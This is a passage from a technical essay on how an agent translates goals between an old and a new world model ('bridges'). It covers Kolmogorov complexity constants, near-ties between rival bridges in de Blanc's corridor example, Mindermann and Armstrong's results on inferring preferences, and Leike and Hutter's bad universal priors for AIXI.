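Delahaye and Zenil estimate a string's complexity by running every machine of some simple type and counting how often the string is output, since strings with short programs should turn up often as the output of random programs. This avoids choosing one machine or writing any interpreters. One experiment used all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and another used the 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates based on its own value and those of its two neighbours.

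For strings of three bits, the Turing machines produced 000 or 111 in about 87% of cases and 010 or 101 in about 9%, a gap of 3.2 bits. The cellular automata put these two groups in the same order, but with a gap of only about a third of a bit. Some of the remaining strings change order. The Turing machines produced 011 more than four times as often as 001, while the cellular automata produced 001 slightly more often. Delahaye and Zenil treat such pairs as equally complex, since reversing 011 and swapping its 0s and 1s gives 001. When strings are grouped this way, the two rankings agree perfectly.

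A disagreement of about three bits is large for strings that are only three bits long, even though it is small compared with 747. The disagreement could also be greater for larger objects. None of the 4,096 Turing machines is universal, so the invariance theorem doesn't imply that their agreement on short strings holds for longer ones.

### Bridges on the same scale

In *LT²C²*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) studied short sequences that people made up while trying to be random. They note that the constant becomes negligible for arbitrarily long sequences but is "a fundamental problem" for short ones. To see which case applies to a bridge, we can start with the plainest way to describe one, a lookup table. The table lists one of the n0 old states for each of the n1 new states. Each entry takes log n0 bits, so the whole table takes n1 · log n0 bits, rounded up. The machine already has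 both models, so the table needs no extra bits to mark its end.

A bridge from de Blanc's five-location corridor to the old four-location corridor takes 5 × 2 = 10 bits. A probabilistic bridge has three free probabilities in each of its five columns, so at ten bits per probability it takes 150 bits. The 10-bit bridge is shorter than every interpreter above except Lynn's one-bit trick, and the 150-bit bridge is shorter than all but that and Tromp's 130-bit interpreter.

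The table below gives the smallest number of states at which a definite (non-probabilistic) lookup table becomes longer than some of these constants.

| Constant | Bits | States in each model, if equal | New states, if the old model has 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal program in combinatory logic | 425 | 70 | 213 |
| Round trip between lambda calculus and combinatory logic | 747 | 111 | 374 |
| Pair inequality | 1,876 | 238 | 939 |
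| Interpreter for an ordinary language, upper estimate | 100,000 | 7,741 | 50,001 |

These thresholds matter because the lookup table also limits the gap between two bridges. Any definite bridge can be written as its table plus some fixed instructions for reading it, so its shortest description can't be longer than that. On Tromp's machine, printing a string of known length takes at most 188 bits more than the string. There are only 4^5 = 1,024 definite maps from the new corridor to the old, so each table fits in 10 bits, and a corridor bridge needs about 200 bits at most, plus whatever it takes to use the string as a map. Probably no two of these bridges differ by 747 bits, so if that is the best available bound on the round-trip constant, the theorem probably can't guarantee the order of any pair of them.

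### Why conditioning makes the constant matter more

For models with a million states, the table for a bridge is far longer than any of these constants, but the bridge's shortest description may not be. Suppose two models of this size are isomorphic and the labels of one are shuffled at random. Let f be the bridge that preserves the structure, and let g send each state to the state with the same number. Without the models as side information, describing f takes a patternless table of millions of bits, while a very short program describes g. The difference is so large that g is simpler on every machine considered here, although g doesn't depend on the structure at all.

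Given both models, a short search program is enough to specify f, as with any isomorphic pair. Tromp's shortest program for the infinite sequence that marks the prime numbers is 167 bits long, which gives some idea of how long a short but non-trivial program is. A program that searches through maps between models might take a few hundred bits. Conditioning has removed an enormous and misleading advantage for g, but the remaining difference is of the same order as the constant. g would still lose on the misfit term, but if two structure-preserving bridges predicted equally well, the choice would depend on comparing programs a few hundred bits long.

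Measuring the models and the bridge together gives a longer description, but the models' length mostly cancels when we compare rival bridges, because every bridge comes with the same two models. The pair inequality, with x as the two models and y as the bridge, gives one of the two bounds needed to show this. The other bound is a converse inequality, for which Tromp gives no explicit constant. So even on a single machine, the gap between two bridges may change by hundreds of bits when we switch from conditional lengths to joint ones.

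### Why a long description does not help

Kolmogorov's remark about *War and Peace* concerns the complexity of one text. Suppose instead that we ask which of two editions is simpler, when they differ by a single comma. Each may have a complexity of millions of bits. The text has about three million characters, so 22 bits are enough to specify where the comma goes. Those bits and a short instruction to insert or delete the comma turn either edition into the other, so their complexities differ by at most a few tens of bits. A difference of a few hundred bits between machines is negligible compared with the complexity of either edition, but it is more than enough to change which edition is simpler.

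The same holds for bridges. A patternless one-to-one table between two models of a million states takes about 18.5 million bits, which is 185 times the upper estimate for an ordinary interpreter. Swapping two of its entries gives a second bridge of about the same length. A program can turn either table into the other by specifying the two entries, which takes 39 bits, and swapping them. The description lengths of the two bridges therefore differ by at most 39 bits plus the length of the swapping instructions, however many bits the bridges have in common.

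## Near-ties: why rival bridges have almost the same length

Two long tables that differ by one swap have nearly the same length, but an agent can usually tell them apart because the wrong table eventually gives wrong predictions. The selection rule has more trouble with bridges that are close in length and predict equally well. Such pairs are common, and even de Blanc's small corridor contains one.

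### Exact ties, near-ties and predictive ties

Two bridges are in an exact tie on a machine if their shortest descriptions have the same length. They are in a near-tie if their lengths differ by no more than the constant by which lengths differ between reasonable reference machines. This boundary is vague because nobody has settled which machines are reasonable, but Kolmogorov's guess would put it at some hundreds of bits. Two bridges are in a predictive tie if they fit equally well, whatever their lengths. Changing the machine can therefore make or break an exact tie but not a predictive one.

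Description length can decide between bridges that predict equally well when their lengths differ greatly. Suppose each model has a million states that all look the same, and every action leads to a random state. Any one-to-one bridge between the models then fits perfectly. Matching the states by number takes a very short program, while a typical one-to-one bridge is a patternless table of millions of bits. No serious candidate for a reference machine would make the typical bridge shorter than the one that matches by number.

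Observations can settle a near-tie, so the choice between two bridges stays open only when they are also in a predictive tie.

### Two bridges for the corridor

Number the five new locations and the four old ones from the left, starting at 1. A bridge that keeps the locations in order and uses every old location has to merge one pair of neighbours. There are four ways to do this, and all have the form

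i ↦ i − [i ≥ t],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the threshold t is 2, 3, 4 or 5. With t = 2 the bridge merges the left end with its neighbour, and with t = 5 it does the same at the right end. Observation rules both out at once, because the agent can see that the neighbour of an end is not itself an end. Two bridges remain:

f(i) = i − [i ≥ 3]

g(i) = i − [i ≥ 4]

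f sends the five new locations to 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, and g sends them to 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. They are mirror images, since g(i) = 5 − f(6 − i). The reflection also swaps the moves left and right, but de Blanc's criterion gives both moves equal weight, so f and g get the same score. With the best reverse bridge for each, it comes to about 10.5 bits. The half-and-half bridge that his search found does slightly better, at a little under 10, so the comparison between f and g matters for an agent whose map class contains only definite bridges.

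To compare their lengths, we need a code for the threshold. The Elias gamma code is a standard prefix-free code for positive whole numbers. To encode a number, we write it in binary and put zeros in front, one fewer than the number of binary digits. The numbers 1 to 5 become 1, 010, 011, 00100 and 00101. The two formulas differ only in their thresholds, so the difference in their lengths is the difference in length between the thresholds' code words. The threshold is 3 for f, which takes three bits, and 4 for g, which takes five, so f is shorter by 2 bits.

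If we number the locations from the right instead, f and g swap formulas, and g is shorter by 2 bits. If we number from the left again but write the test as ">", the thresholds become 2 and 3, which take three bits each, and the bridges are equally long. Many programming languages count from 0, which lowers both thresholds by one.

| Numbering from the left | Test | Threshold in f | Threshold in g | Shorter bridge |
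|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1 | ≥ | 3 (3 bits) | 4 (5 bits) | f, by 2 bits |
| Starting at 1 | > | 2 (3 bits) | 3 (3 bits) | exact tie |
| Starting at 0 | ≥ | 2 (3 bits) | 3 (3 bits) | exact tie |
| Starting at 0 | > | 1 (1 bit) | 2 (3 bits) | f, by 2 bits |

Numbering from the right swaps f and g in every row. An agent that weights each bridge by 2^(−l) would therefore give f four times as much weight as g, equal weight, or a quarter as much, depending on conventions unrelated to corridors.

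The choice between f and g matters for some goals. Suppose the agent wants to stand in the right half of the corridor, where old locations 3 and 4 have utility 1 and the other two have utility 0. Translating this goal with f gives utility 1 to new locations 4 and 5, while g also gives utility 1 to the middle location. An agent that starts at the left end would stop after two steps if it used g and after three if it used f.

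In general, the two translated utility functions differ only at the middle location, where f gives the utility of old location 2 and g gives that of old location 3. There are 16 goals of the form "stand in one of these old locations", one for each set of old locations, and half of them treat locations 2 and 3 differently.

### Why a short conversion program is enough

The argument that limited the gap between two editions of *War and Peace* applies to any two bridges that short programs can turn into each other. Suppose a program p outputs g when it receives f, and a program q outputs f when it receives g. If |p| is the length of p, and c is the number of bits needed to pass the output of one program to the next, then

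K_U(g) ≤ K_U(f) + |p| + c

K_U(f) ≤ K_U(g) + |q| + c,

so the bit gap between f and g is at most the length of the longer program plus c.

*Information Distance* (2010) defines the max distance between two strings x and y as the larger of K(x | y) and K(y | x). According to *Normalized Information Distance* (2008), this equals, up to a logarithmic term, the length of the shortest single program that turns x into y and y into x. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* points out that joining two programs end to end gives a triangle inequality, and that the distance from x to the empty string is K(x). The complexities of two strings therefore can't differ by more than roughly the distance between them.

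The same program converts f to g and g to f. It replaces i by 6 − i, applies the bridge it has received, and subtracts the result from 5. The machine already has both models, so it can compute the numbers 5 and 6 from them. Even in Tromp's very small languages, this program is probably much shorter than the 747 bits that bound the round trip between the two languages. The bound on the gap holds on every universal machine, but c depends on the machine. On a machine built to reverse the ranking of two long bridges, c is nearly as long as the built-in bridge.

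Several kinds of change to a bridge need only a short program. Symmetries are the most troublesome because they also produce predictive ties. If rearranging the states of the new model leaves all its rules unchanged, then rearranging them before applying a bridge gives another bridge that fits equally well. For example, if the new model contains ten interchangeable particles and the old model had a name for each, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match particles with names. Since 22 bits are enough to pick one, the lengths of these bridges differ by at most about 22 bits, plus the constant.

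Labels can hide a symmetry between parts of a model. In a talk on Occam's razor, Armstrong draws an agent as a diagram in which observations feed into knowledge, knowledge has some influence on preferences, and the two together produce an action. Without the labels, "knowledge" and "preferences" could change places, because they have the same form in the diagram.

Thresholds produce families of near-ties even without any symmetry. An old model might divide rooms into cold and hot, while the new one gives their temperature in whole degrees. Observations may narrow down the threshold between cold and hot without fixing it, and the gamma code lengths of any two thresholds between 1 and 1,000 differ by at most 18 bits.

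A short conversion program guarantees a small gap in length, but unrelated bridges can also have similar lengths. There are fewer than 2^(L − 10) programs shorter than L − 10 bits, so in a map class of 2^L bridges, fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than L. If a short program can list the class, each bridge can be identified by its position in the list, so none needs much more than L bits. Nearly all the bridges in a large class of this kind therefore have almost the same length, though most of them predict badly and will never be serious candidates.

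### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The theorem that comes closest to the problem of bridges concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer, even for a perfectly rational agent. Suppose r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows, and β is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that every reward of the form

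r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

is compatible with the same behaviour, whatever function h one chooses. When h has a short description, a short program can add or remove it, so these rewards are near-ties. They do little harm as long as the environment stays the same, because they all recommend the same actions.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a worse case, in which the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The reward gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward into a policy, which fixes one action for every state. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely, so further observation can't help.

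Somebody who eats cake every day might love cake and plan well. They might also hate cake and plan so badly that they always do what they like least, or have no preferences and eat cake out of habit. The paper's first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy π, given a suitable planner. This is easy to prove, since a planner can output π whatever the reward is.

One might hope that simplicity would rule out the strange pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong show that it doesn't, using six basic operations:

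1. Attach the zero reward to a planner, which turns p into (p, 0).
2. Attach the greedy planner G to a reward, which turns R into (G, R). In each state G takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. Run the planner on the reward, which turns (p, R) into the policy p(R).
4. Negate both parts, which turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative.
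5. Turn a policy π into the indifferent planner I_π, which outputs π whatever the reward is.
6. Turn a policy π into the reward R_π, which is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action.

Operation 3 recovers π from any pair compatible with it. Operations 5 and 1 then produce (I_π, 0), the person with habits and no preferences. Operations 6 and 2 produce (G, R_π), the person who makes every decision perfectly. Operation 4 turns (G, R_π) into (−G, −R_π), the person who does everything wrong and dislikes all of it. The paper calls these three pairs degenerate.

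A language is c-reasonable if none of these three sequences, nor operation 4 by itself, ever adds more than c bits to the shortest description of a pair. In such a language, the shortest description of each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than that of the compatible pair with the shortest description (Proposition 7). This is because applying the three sequences to that compatible pair produces the degenerate pairs, and each sequence adds at most c bits.

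The description lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R) also differ by at most c bits (Proposition 8). Applying operation 4 twice gives back the original pair, so the bound holds in both directions. The argument is the same as the one about conversion programs, with negation in place of reflection. If the simplest account of what a person wants were a sensible one, an account on which the person wants the exact opposite would be almost as simple.

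Both propositions depend on the language, and Mindermann and Armstrong accept that a contrived language can make the true pair the shortest by far. They leave open which languages are reasonable, and their definition sets c at whatever value seems "intuitively low enough". But the condition on the language is weaker than requiring two machines to emulate each other with short programs. It applies to one language at a time and requires only that negating a function or searching for the largest value take little code. An appendix extends the results to complexity measures that also count running time.

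### What is proved and what is conjectured

The propositions don't determine how long the true pair is. The paper's informal headline theorem also includes the claim that degenerate pairs are simpler than any pair people would find reasonable, but this claim is Conjecture 9, and the arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about human error. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must imply how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so any split of behaviour into planner and reward includes many arbitrary choices. Mindermann and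 Armstrong add that people have long looked for a simple way to split behaviour, without success.

An online reply objects that this would prove too much, since physics also splits something observable, the history of the universe, into laws and initial conditions. Degenerate splits exist there too, such as an empty starting state with the law "this exact history happens", yet most people expect simplicity to lead to the real laws. The reply adds that the arguments for Conjecture 9 show only that the reasonable pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. The reasonable pair might itself be that shortest program, in which case the degenerate pairs, which have the policy as an ingredient, would be slightly longer.

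Defenders of the conjecture answer that a reasonable pair determines both the behaviour and its errors, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one. In the degenerate pairs, the errors are trivial. The reasonable pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both the behaviour and the errors. If no short program derives the errors from the behaviour, the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists.

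The objection weakens the case for Conjecture 9 but does not affect the propositions. Even if the reasonable pair were the shortest, Proposition 7 would limit its lead over the degenerate pairs to c bits, and Proposition 8 would limit its lead over its own negative in the same way. The reasonable pair could therefore be much longer than a degenerate pair, but at most slightly shorter. The comparison with physics also overlooks a difference in how the splits are used. All splits that reproduce the history of the universe agree about what happens and differ only about what would have happened in other circumstances. People who split behaviour want the reward by itself, and the reward differs between the near-tied pairs.

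Mindermann and Armstrong propose to fix this by adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that no observation could supply. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An observer could exclude the three degenerate pairs by name with a few extra bits, but useful assumptions have to be more specific, because other pairs would replace those three, such as one whose planner follows habit in half of all states and is greedy in the rest.

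A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, allow the person to start out badly and improve. They assume either that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero or that the person's behaviour converges to noisy rationality. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

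Looking inside the agent can also help. Suppose Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and decides to call, although her opponent Bob has been betting as if he had the one hand that beats hers. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may like Bob, want him to win, and trust his confidence. The two rewards are exact negatives here. An observer who could read her algorithm would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But this works only if the observer knows what each part of the algorithm stands for, and the diagram with the erased labels shows why that is hard.

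### How far the result carries over to bridges

Bridges leave less room for degenerate solutions than planners do. Nothing restricts the planner, so one can be chosen to fit any reward, whereas de Blanc restricts the bridge by fixing both world models and requiring them to share their actions and observations. The bridge that sends every new location to old location 1 is about as simple as the zero reward, but the first observation of anything other than the left end refutes it. Proposition 7 therefore has no general counterpart for bridges.

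Proposition 8 has a counterpart when the models have a symmetry that the agent can't detect from its observations. Suppose the old model includes a lamp in a sealed box and a button that switches it on and off, and nothing the agent can observe depends on the lamp. The new model describes the same box in terms of electric charge, and it also has two hidden states that the button swaps. One bridge maps the first new state to "on" and the second to "off", and the other bridge does the reverse. Both bridges always give the same predictions, and a program that negates its input turns either into the other. But an agent whose goal is to keep the lamp on would take opposite actions depending on which bridge it used.

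Two of de Blanc's requirements also conflict in this example. The bridge must ignore labels, and it must be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. The two states of the lamp are structurally alike, so a rule that ignores labels has to treat both bridges the same way. It can do this only by mapping each new state to "on" and "off" with probability one half each, which is not an isomorphism. The translated goal then has utility one half everywhere, so the agent becomes indifferent between the lamp's states.

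It is harder to say whether Conjecture 9 has a counterpart. The intended bridge may well contain arbitrary choices that don't improve its predictions, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Each choice adds bits, so the intended bridge could be longer than the simplest one that fits. Nobody seems to have tested this on a realistic pair of models.

If someone can judge the new states, their judgements may remove the ambiguity without any appeal to simplicity. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider a person who judges an AI's behaviour by its features. The judgement is the sum of how much the person likes each feature, weighted by how strongly they believe it is present. If we know these beliefs, we can infer from the person's feedback how they value any possible behaviour, up to an ambiguity that Lang and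 Forré describe exactly. This ambiguity vanishes when the linear span of the beliefs contains every combination of features that can occur.

Their theory also lets someone use a different set of features, provided that some linear translation into the person's own features agrees with the person's beliefs about the observations. Nobody then has to choose the shortest translation. In the corridor, the missing information is a judgement about the middle location, which the old utility function can't supply.

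### Complexity that moves between the laws and the link to experience

So far we have held the new world model fixed and varied only the bridge. If an agent chooses the model and the bridge together, it can move bits from one to the other. An example comes from work on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains its own computations.

An agent called Cai sees a sequence of cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M) in groups of four: CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. Cai supposes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, whose tiles are black, white or gray and change according to fixed local laws. It also supposes each group shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Two hypotheses account for all sixteen colours.

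| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Neighbouring gray and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. | Neighbouring gray and white tiles exchange shades. Nothing else changes. |
| Link to experience | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan. |

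Hypothesis A has a simpler link to experience than Hypothesis B but more complex laws. If each rule and each exception counts as one clause, A has four clauses of law and three of link, while B has one and four, so B is two clauses shorter. A clause that picks out a few shades and directions might take ten or twenty bits, so the gap is a few tens of bits, which makes this a near-tie. The totals would tie exactly in a language where B's one exception took as many bits as A's three extra laws.

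A and B predict different colours later on, so they are not in a predictive tie, and Cai can wait to see which colours appear. But each belongs to a family of hypotheses that no observation can separate. If Cai exchanges the words "black" and "white" throughout the laws, the starting grid and the link to experience, the predicted colours stay the same. There are six ways to rearrange three shades, so each hypothesis has six versions of nearly the same length. If Cai's old goal was to be surrounded by black tiles, the six versions disagree about which experiences would show that it had succeeded.

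Putting all the complexity in either the world model or its links to experience gives absurd results here too. If complicated links carry no penalty, the whole universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some elaborate experience. If only the simplest link is acceptable, the world has to consist of objects shaped exactly like the agent's experiences. Degenerate planner-reward pairs have the same form, with nearly all the complexity in either the planner or the reward.

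Counting the length of both parts removes the advantage of such shifts, but it doesn't break the ties. An agent in the corridor could label each new location with the number of an old one, and then use the bridge "read the label". The bridge becomes trivial, and the model grows by the length of the labels. For f the labels are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, and for g they are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. At two bits per label, each list takes ten bits.

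## Bad universal priors and what they imply for bridges

Experience corrects a badly chosen reference machine when the agent only has to predict a sequence, but it may never do so when the agent chooses its own actions. If the machine favours the wrong one of two bridges in a predictive tie, ordinary observation can't correct it, because both bridges predict the same observations.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

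Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over all computable hypotheses about it. Each hypothesis μ has a prior weight w(μ), typically 2^(−K(μ)), and the average, or mixture, gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(μ) · μ(x).

Suppose the true hypothesis μ is deterministic, so it gives the actual sequence probability 1, and we always predict whichever bit is more probable under ξ. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* contains a short proof that we make at most K(μ) mistakes. Whenever we predict wrongly, the bit that occurs has probability at most 1/2 under ξ, given the bits before it. The probability of the sequence so far is the product of its bits' conditional probabilities, so after E mistakes it is at most 2^(−E). It is also at least w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), because μ alone contributes that much to the sum that defines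 ξ, so E is at most K(μ).

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a slightly larger bound, about 1.39 · K(μ) plus a constant, by a method that also covers random sequences. Even someone who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes on random sequences. If that person makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes more, but the excess grows only with the square root of E.

Changing the machine raises K(μ) by at most the length of an interpreter for the old machine on the new one, so it raises the bound on mistakes by no more than that. For example, Tromp's interpreter is 130 bits long, so moving from combinatory logic to the lambda calculus adds at most 130 to the bound, even for a sequence of a billion bits.

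Different machines can still lead to different predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix a sequence first and choose two machines afterwards, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. The guarantee is only that the number of mistakes on a computable sequence is finite on every machine. It holds because the next bit arrives whatever we predict, so a bad prior can't prevent us from seeing the evidence against it.

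### AIXI and the mixing lemma

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts. It averages over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though others may do better in a particular environment.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how much AIXI depends on the reference machine. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment specifies the probability of every sequence of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, and its value in an environment is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

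Their main tool is a lemma about mixtures. Let ξ be a universal mixture, let ρ be any environment in the class, and let q and q′ be rational numbers with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. The proof is one line: multiply every old weight by q, which leaves it positive, and add q′ to the weight of ρ. A prior therefore remains universal when 99.9% of its weight goes to one environment of our choice. The machine that reversed two bridges by giving one of them a one-bit program works in the same way.

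### The indifference prior

The first bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between all actions (Theorem 6). It applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and U is an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter define a new machine by

U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s),

where s is a string of m bits, p is an ordinary program and a is the sequence of actions. The operation xor flips each action for which the corresponding bit of s is 1.

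The universal prior on U′ comes from feeding the machine random bits, so every s is equally likely. The sequence of actions that reaches U is therefore uniformly random, whatever actions the agent takes. Suppose m = 1 and, on U, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. On U′, half of all programs swap the two actions, so each action has an expected reward of one half. The same averaging happens over all m steps and for all environments. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

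Leike and Hutter accept that this machine is unnatural. All of its programs are longer than m bits, and the construction depends on the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer while the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior is more serious, because it works for agents with unlimited lifetimes and can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Theorem 7 takes a computable policy π, a universal mixture ξ and a number ε > 0. It constructs another universal mixture ξ′, under which π's next action is the only optimal one for as long as the agent has followed π and the expected reward of continuing is above ε. The proof has five steps:

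1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
2. Let ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. By the mixing lemma, this is a universal mixture.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every history the same probability, so Bayes's rule never changes their relative weights. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights remain 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
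4. Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ, because ν and ξ agree about it. By assumption, this value is above ε.
5. Deviating has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its value under ξ′ is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% confident that deviating from π leads to hell, however long it runs. It deviates only if the reward it expects from following π falls almost to zero.

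Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each one it gets wrong. A policy that gets only every third bit right has an average reward of one third, so a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow it and do worse than an agent that guesses at random. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can similarly get stuck on any machine that pays more than zero on average. The prediction task doesn't have this problem if the agent cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the future then has no effect.

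Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. It stays wrong only about actions it never takes, and it avoids those actions because of its wrong expectations about them.

A later construction resembles rival bridges even more closely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any deviation. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original, and no observation made while following π can distinguish the two. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a prior under which AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour.

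### Scores that depend on the machine

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter show what can happen when the two priors differ.

They first use discounting to extend the dogmatic prior. Rewards after some step k contribute less than ε to the total, so it is enough to control the agent's first k actions. For any computable policy, there is then a version of AIXI whose value is within ε of that policy's in every environment. Three results follow:

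- Some version of AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score on any given Legg-Hutter measure (Corollary 13). To find it, take a computable policy that scores almost as badly as possible and make AIXI imitate it.
- For any given version of AIXI, there is a measure on which it scores at most ε while the best policies score at least 1 − ε (Corollary 14). This measure puts weight 1 − ε on an environment in which AIXI's own first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever.
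- For any computable policy, there is a measure on which it scores within ε of the maximum (Corollary 15). "Do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that doesn't depend on the prior. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because whenever another policy acts differently, some environment rewards the first policy's choice for ever and punishes the other's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its merits depend on the reference machine.

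### How far the bad machines are from good ones

Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the length of the program that a machine this harmful, U′, needs to emulate an ordinary machine, U, and on the length of the program needed for the reverse. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself.

| Bad prior | Extra bits for U to run U′ | Extra bits for U′ to run U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
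| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log ε, rounded up |

For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run every ordinary program with only 7 extra bits, yet the agent's behaviour may be completely different. (The proof gives ξ weight ε/2, which would require 8 bits, but weights of 1 − ε for ν and ε for ξ also work and save a bit.)

In the other direction, the prefix must also describe the favoured policy π. If π is a long table of peculiar actions, the ordinary machine needs a long prefix to emulate the dogmatic one, which gives us a reason to reject the dogmatic machine as contrived. But "always take action 0" has a very short description. Tromp's self-interpreter for the binary lambda calculus is 232 bits long, so for a policy this simple, the whole prefix might be a few hundred bits. That would put the dogmatic machine within the range that Kolmogorov expected of reasonable machines.

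### Why a bias between tied bridges would last

The mixing lemma applies to bridges with hardly any change. Take a universal prior over bridges, multiply every weight by 0.01, and add 0.99 to the weight of a favourite. Every bridge still has a positive weight, and emulating the old machine again takes about 7 bits. If a rival predicts better than the favourite, observations will eventually overcome this advantage, as they do in Solomonoff's method. If the rival is tied with the favourite, they won't. The argument has three premises:

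1. Two bridges in a predictive tie give every observation the same probability.
2. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what was observed.
3. The starting odds between two bridges depend on their bit gap, which depends on the reference machine.

For tied bridges the ratio is always 1, so the odds never change, and the machine's bias lasts as long as the agent keeps the same machine. If the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 between f and g in the corridor, the odds will still be 4 to 1 after a million more moves, whichever bridge they favour.

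This is an inference from how the dogmatic prior works, not a theorem of Leike and Hutter, who don't discuss bridges. AIXI doesn't need a bridge, because it receives its rewards directly as part of its input. The mechanisms also differ. The ordinary environment and the punishing one make different predictions, and a single deviation from π could show which is right, but the agent doesn't deviate because the expected punishment is too great. Tied bridges make no different predictions for the agent to test, so being willing to explore doesn't help. The possible damage is smaller, though, because the choice between f and g affects only the value of one location, while a dogmatic prior can control everything the agent does.

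Statisticians have long dealt with the same arithmetic in what they call partial identification, where data can narrow a quantity to a set of values but no further. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes that the likelihood is flat within the set, so the data never revise the prior there, even in the limit. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the limiting distribution and likewise finds that the prior alone determines the weights within the set that the data identify. For bridges, observations can greatly raise the combined weight of f and g against worse candidates, but they can't change how that weight is divided between f and g.

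### Do tied bridges always fit equally well?

The premise most open to challenge is that the two bridges give every observation the same probability. Bayes's rule is not in dispute, and the corridor example shows that the starting odds can depend on trivial conventions.

On one reading, the agent would expect the same observations whichever bridge it used, good or bad, because the new world model makes the predictions. Observations affect the choice between bridges only through the misfit term of the selection rule, so they can't favor either of two bridges with the same misfit.

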